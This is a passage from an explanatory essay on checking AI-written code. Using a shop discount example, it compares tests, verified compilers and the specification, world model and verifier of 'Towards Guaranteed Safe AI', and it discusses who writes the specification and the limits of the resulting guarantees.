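| Translate it into another language | nearly everything, apart from differences between the languages |
| Fix a bug | everything except the faulty behaviour |
| Add a feature | everything the feature shouldn't affect |
| Write a new program | nothing |

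Fixing a bug can be harder than the table suggests, because someone first has to decide which behaviour is faulty, and other programs may rely on that behaviour.

#### Tests as a substitute

Developers usually describe new behaviour with tests. For example, a test might check that a returning customer pays 90 euros for a basket worth 100. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that passing tests is evidence only about the behaviour they check, even in refactoring, where the old program is available for comparison.

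For a new feature, the tests may be the only precise description of what the program should do. If the agent misunderstands a request for a 10% discount and subtracts 10 euros instead, a test that expects 90 euros for a 100-euro basket still passes. But a customer with a 20-euro basket pays 10 euros instead of 18. A second test with a different basket would catch the mistake, if the person who writes it understands the request. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

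### Who writes the specification

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of proposed approaches to guaranteeing the safety of AI systems that have no earlier program to preserve. Each approach has three parts. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

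A verified compiler has the same parts. For CompCert, the specification is the source program, which the programmer has already written, and the world model consists of formal descriptions of C and the processor's instructions. For the shop's discount, somebody would have to write a new specification. It could be a short rule, such as that no customer ever pays less than the goods cost the shop. The world model would have to cover anything that could affect whether the rule holds, such as how the payment company responds when a connection fails.

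A short specification is easier for people to check than a long program. It can also rule out a serious harm without describing everything the feature should do. The shop's rule would apply to any code the agent wrote and would limit the damage from a badly written discount. This resembles checked code generation, except that the checker compares the code with a rule instead of an earlier program.

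One objection is that people may leave something important out of the specification. A discount that never takes the price below cost could still favour the wrong customers or reveal who has shopped there before. Compilers have the same weakness, since their definition of correctness doesn't cover running time or secrets left in memory. But researchers have studied those omissions for years, while each new feature would bring new ones.

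The world model can also be wrong. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of breaking the rule is at most ε if the world model is right, and that the chance of the model being wrong is δ. All that follows is

probability of breaking the rule ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million but δ is 1%, the guarantee limits the chance of error only to about 1%. A verifier can reduce ε, but it can't establish δ, because δ depends on facts about the world. By contrast, the C standard defines what a C program means, so a compiler's developers can look up most of what they need.

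*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly answers this by recommending that the world model be cautious where possible and allow for more than will actually happen. The shop's developers could assume that the payment company might send any response at any time. A proof based on this assumption would hold whatever the company did. A compiler is similarly cautious when it assumes that two instructions might use the same memory. However, the verifier may then reject designs that would have worked. This approach is also much easier to apply to a payment connection than to questions about people, such as how customers will react to a price.

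A language model could also write the specification, but someone who knows what the owner wants would then have to read and check it. Otherwise, if the model misunderstood the request, the verifier could prove that the program meets a specification that is itself wrong. Checking the specification this way is practical only if it is short and clear.

A specification that settled every question about the discount, including delivery costs and refunds, would no longer be short, and could take as much work to write as the feature itself. The owner would then effectively have written the program, leaving the model only to turn it into efficient code, as a compiler does.
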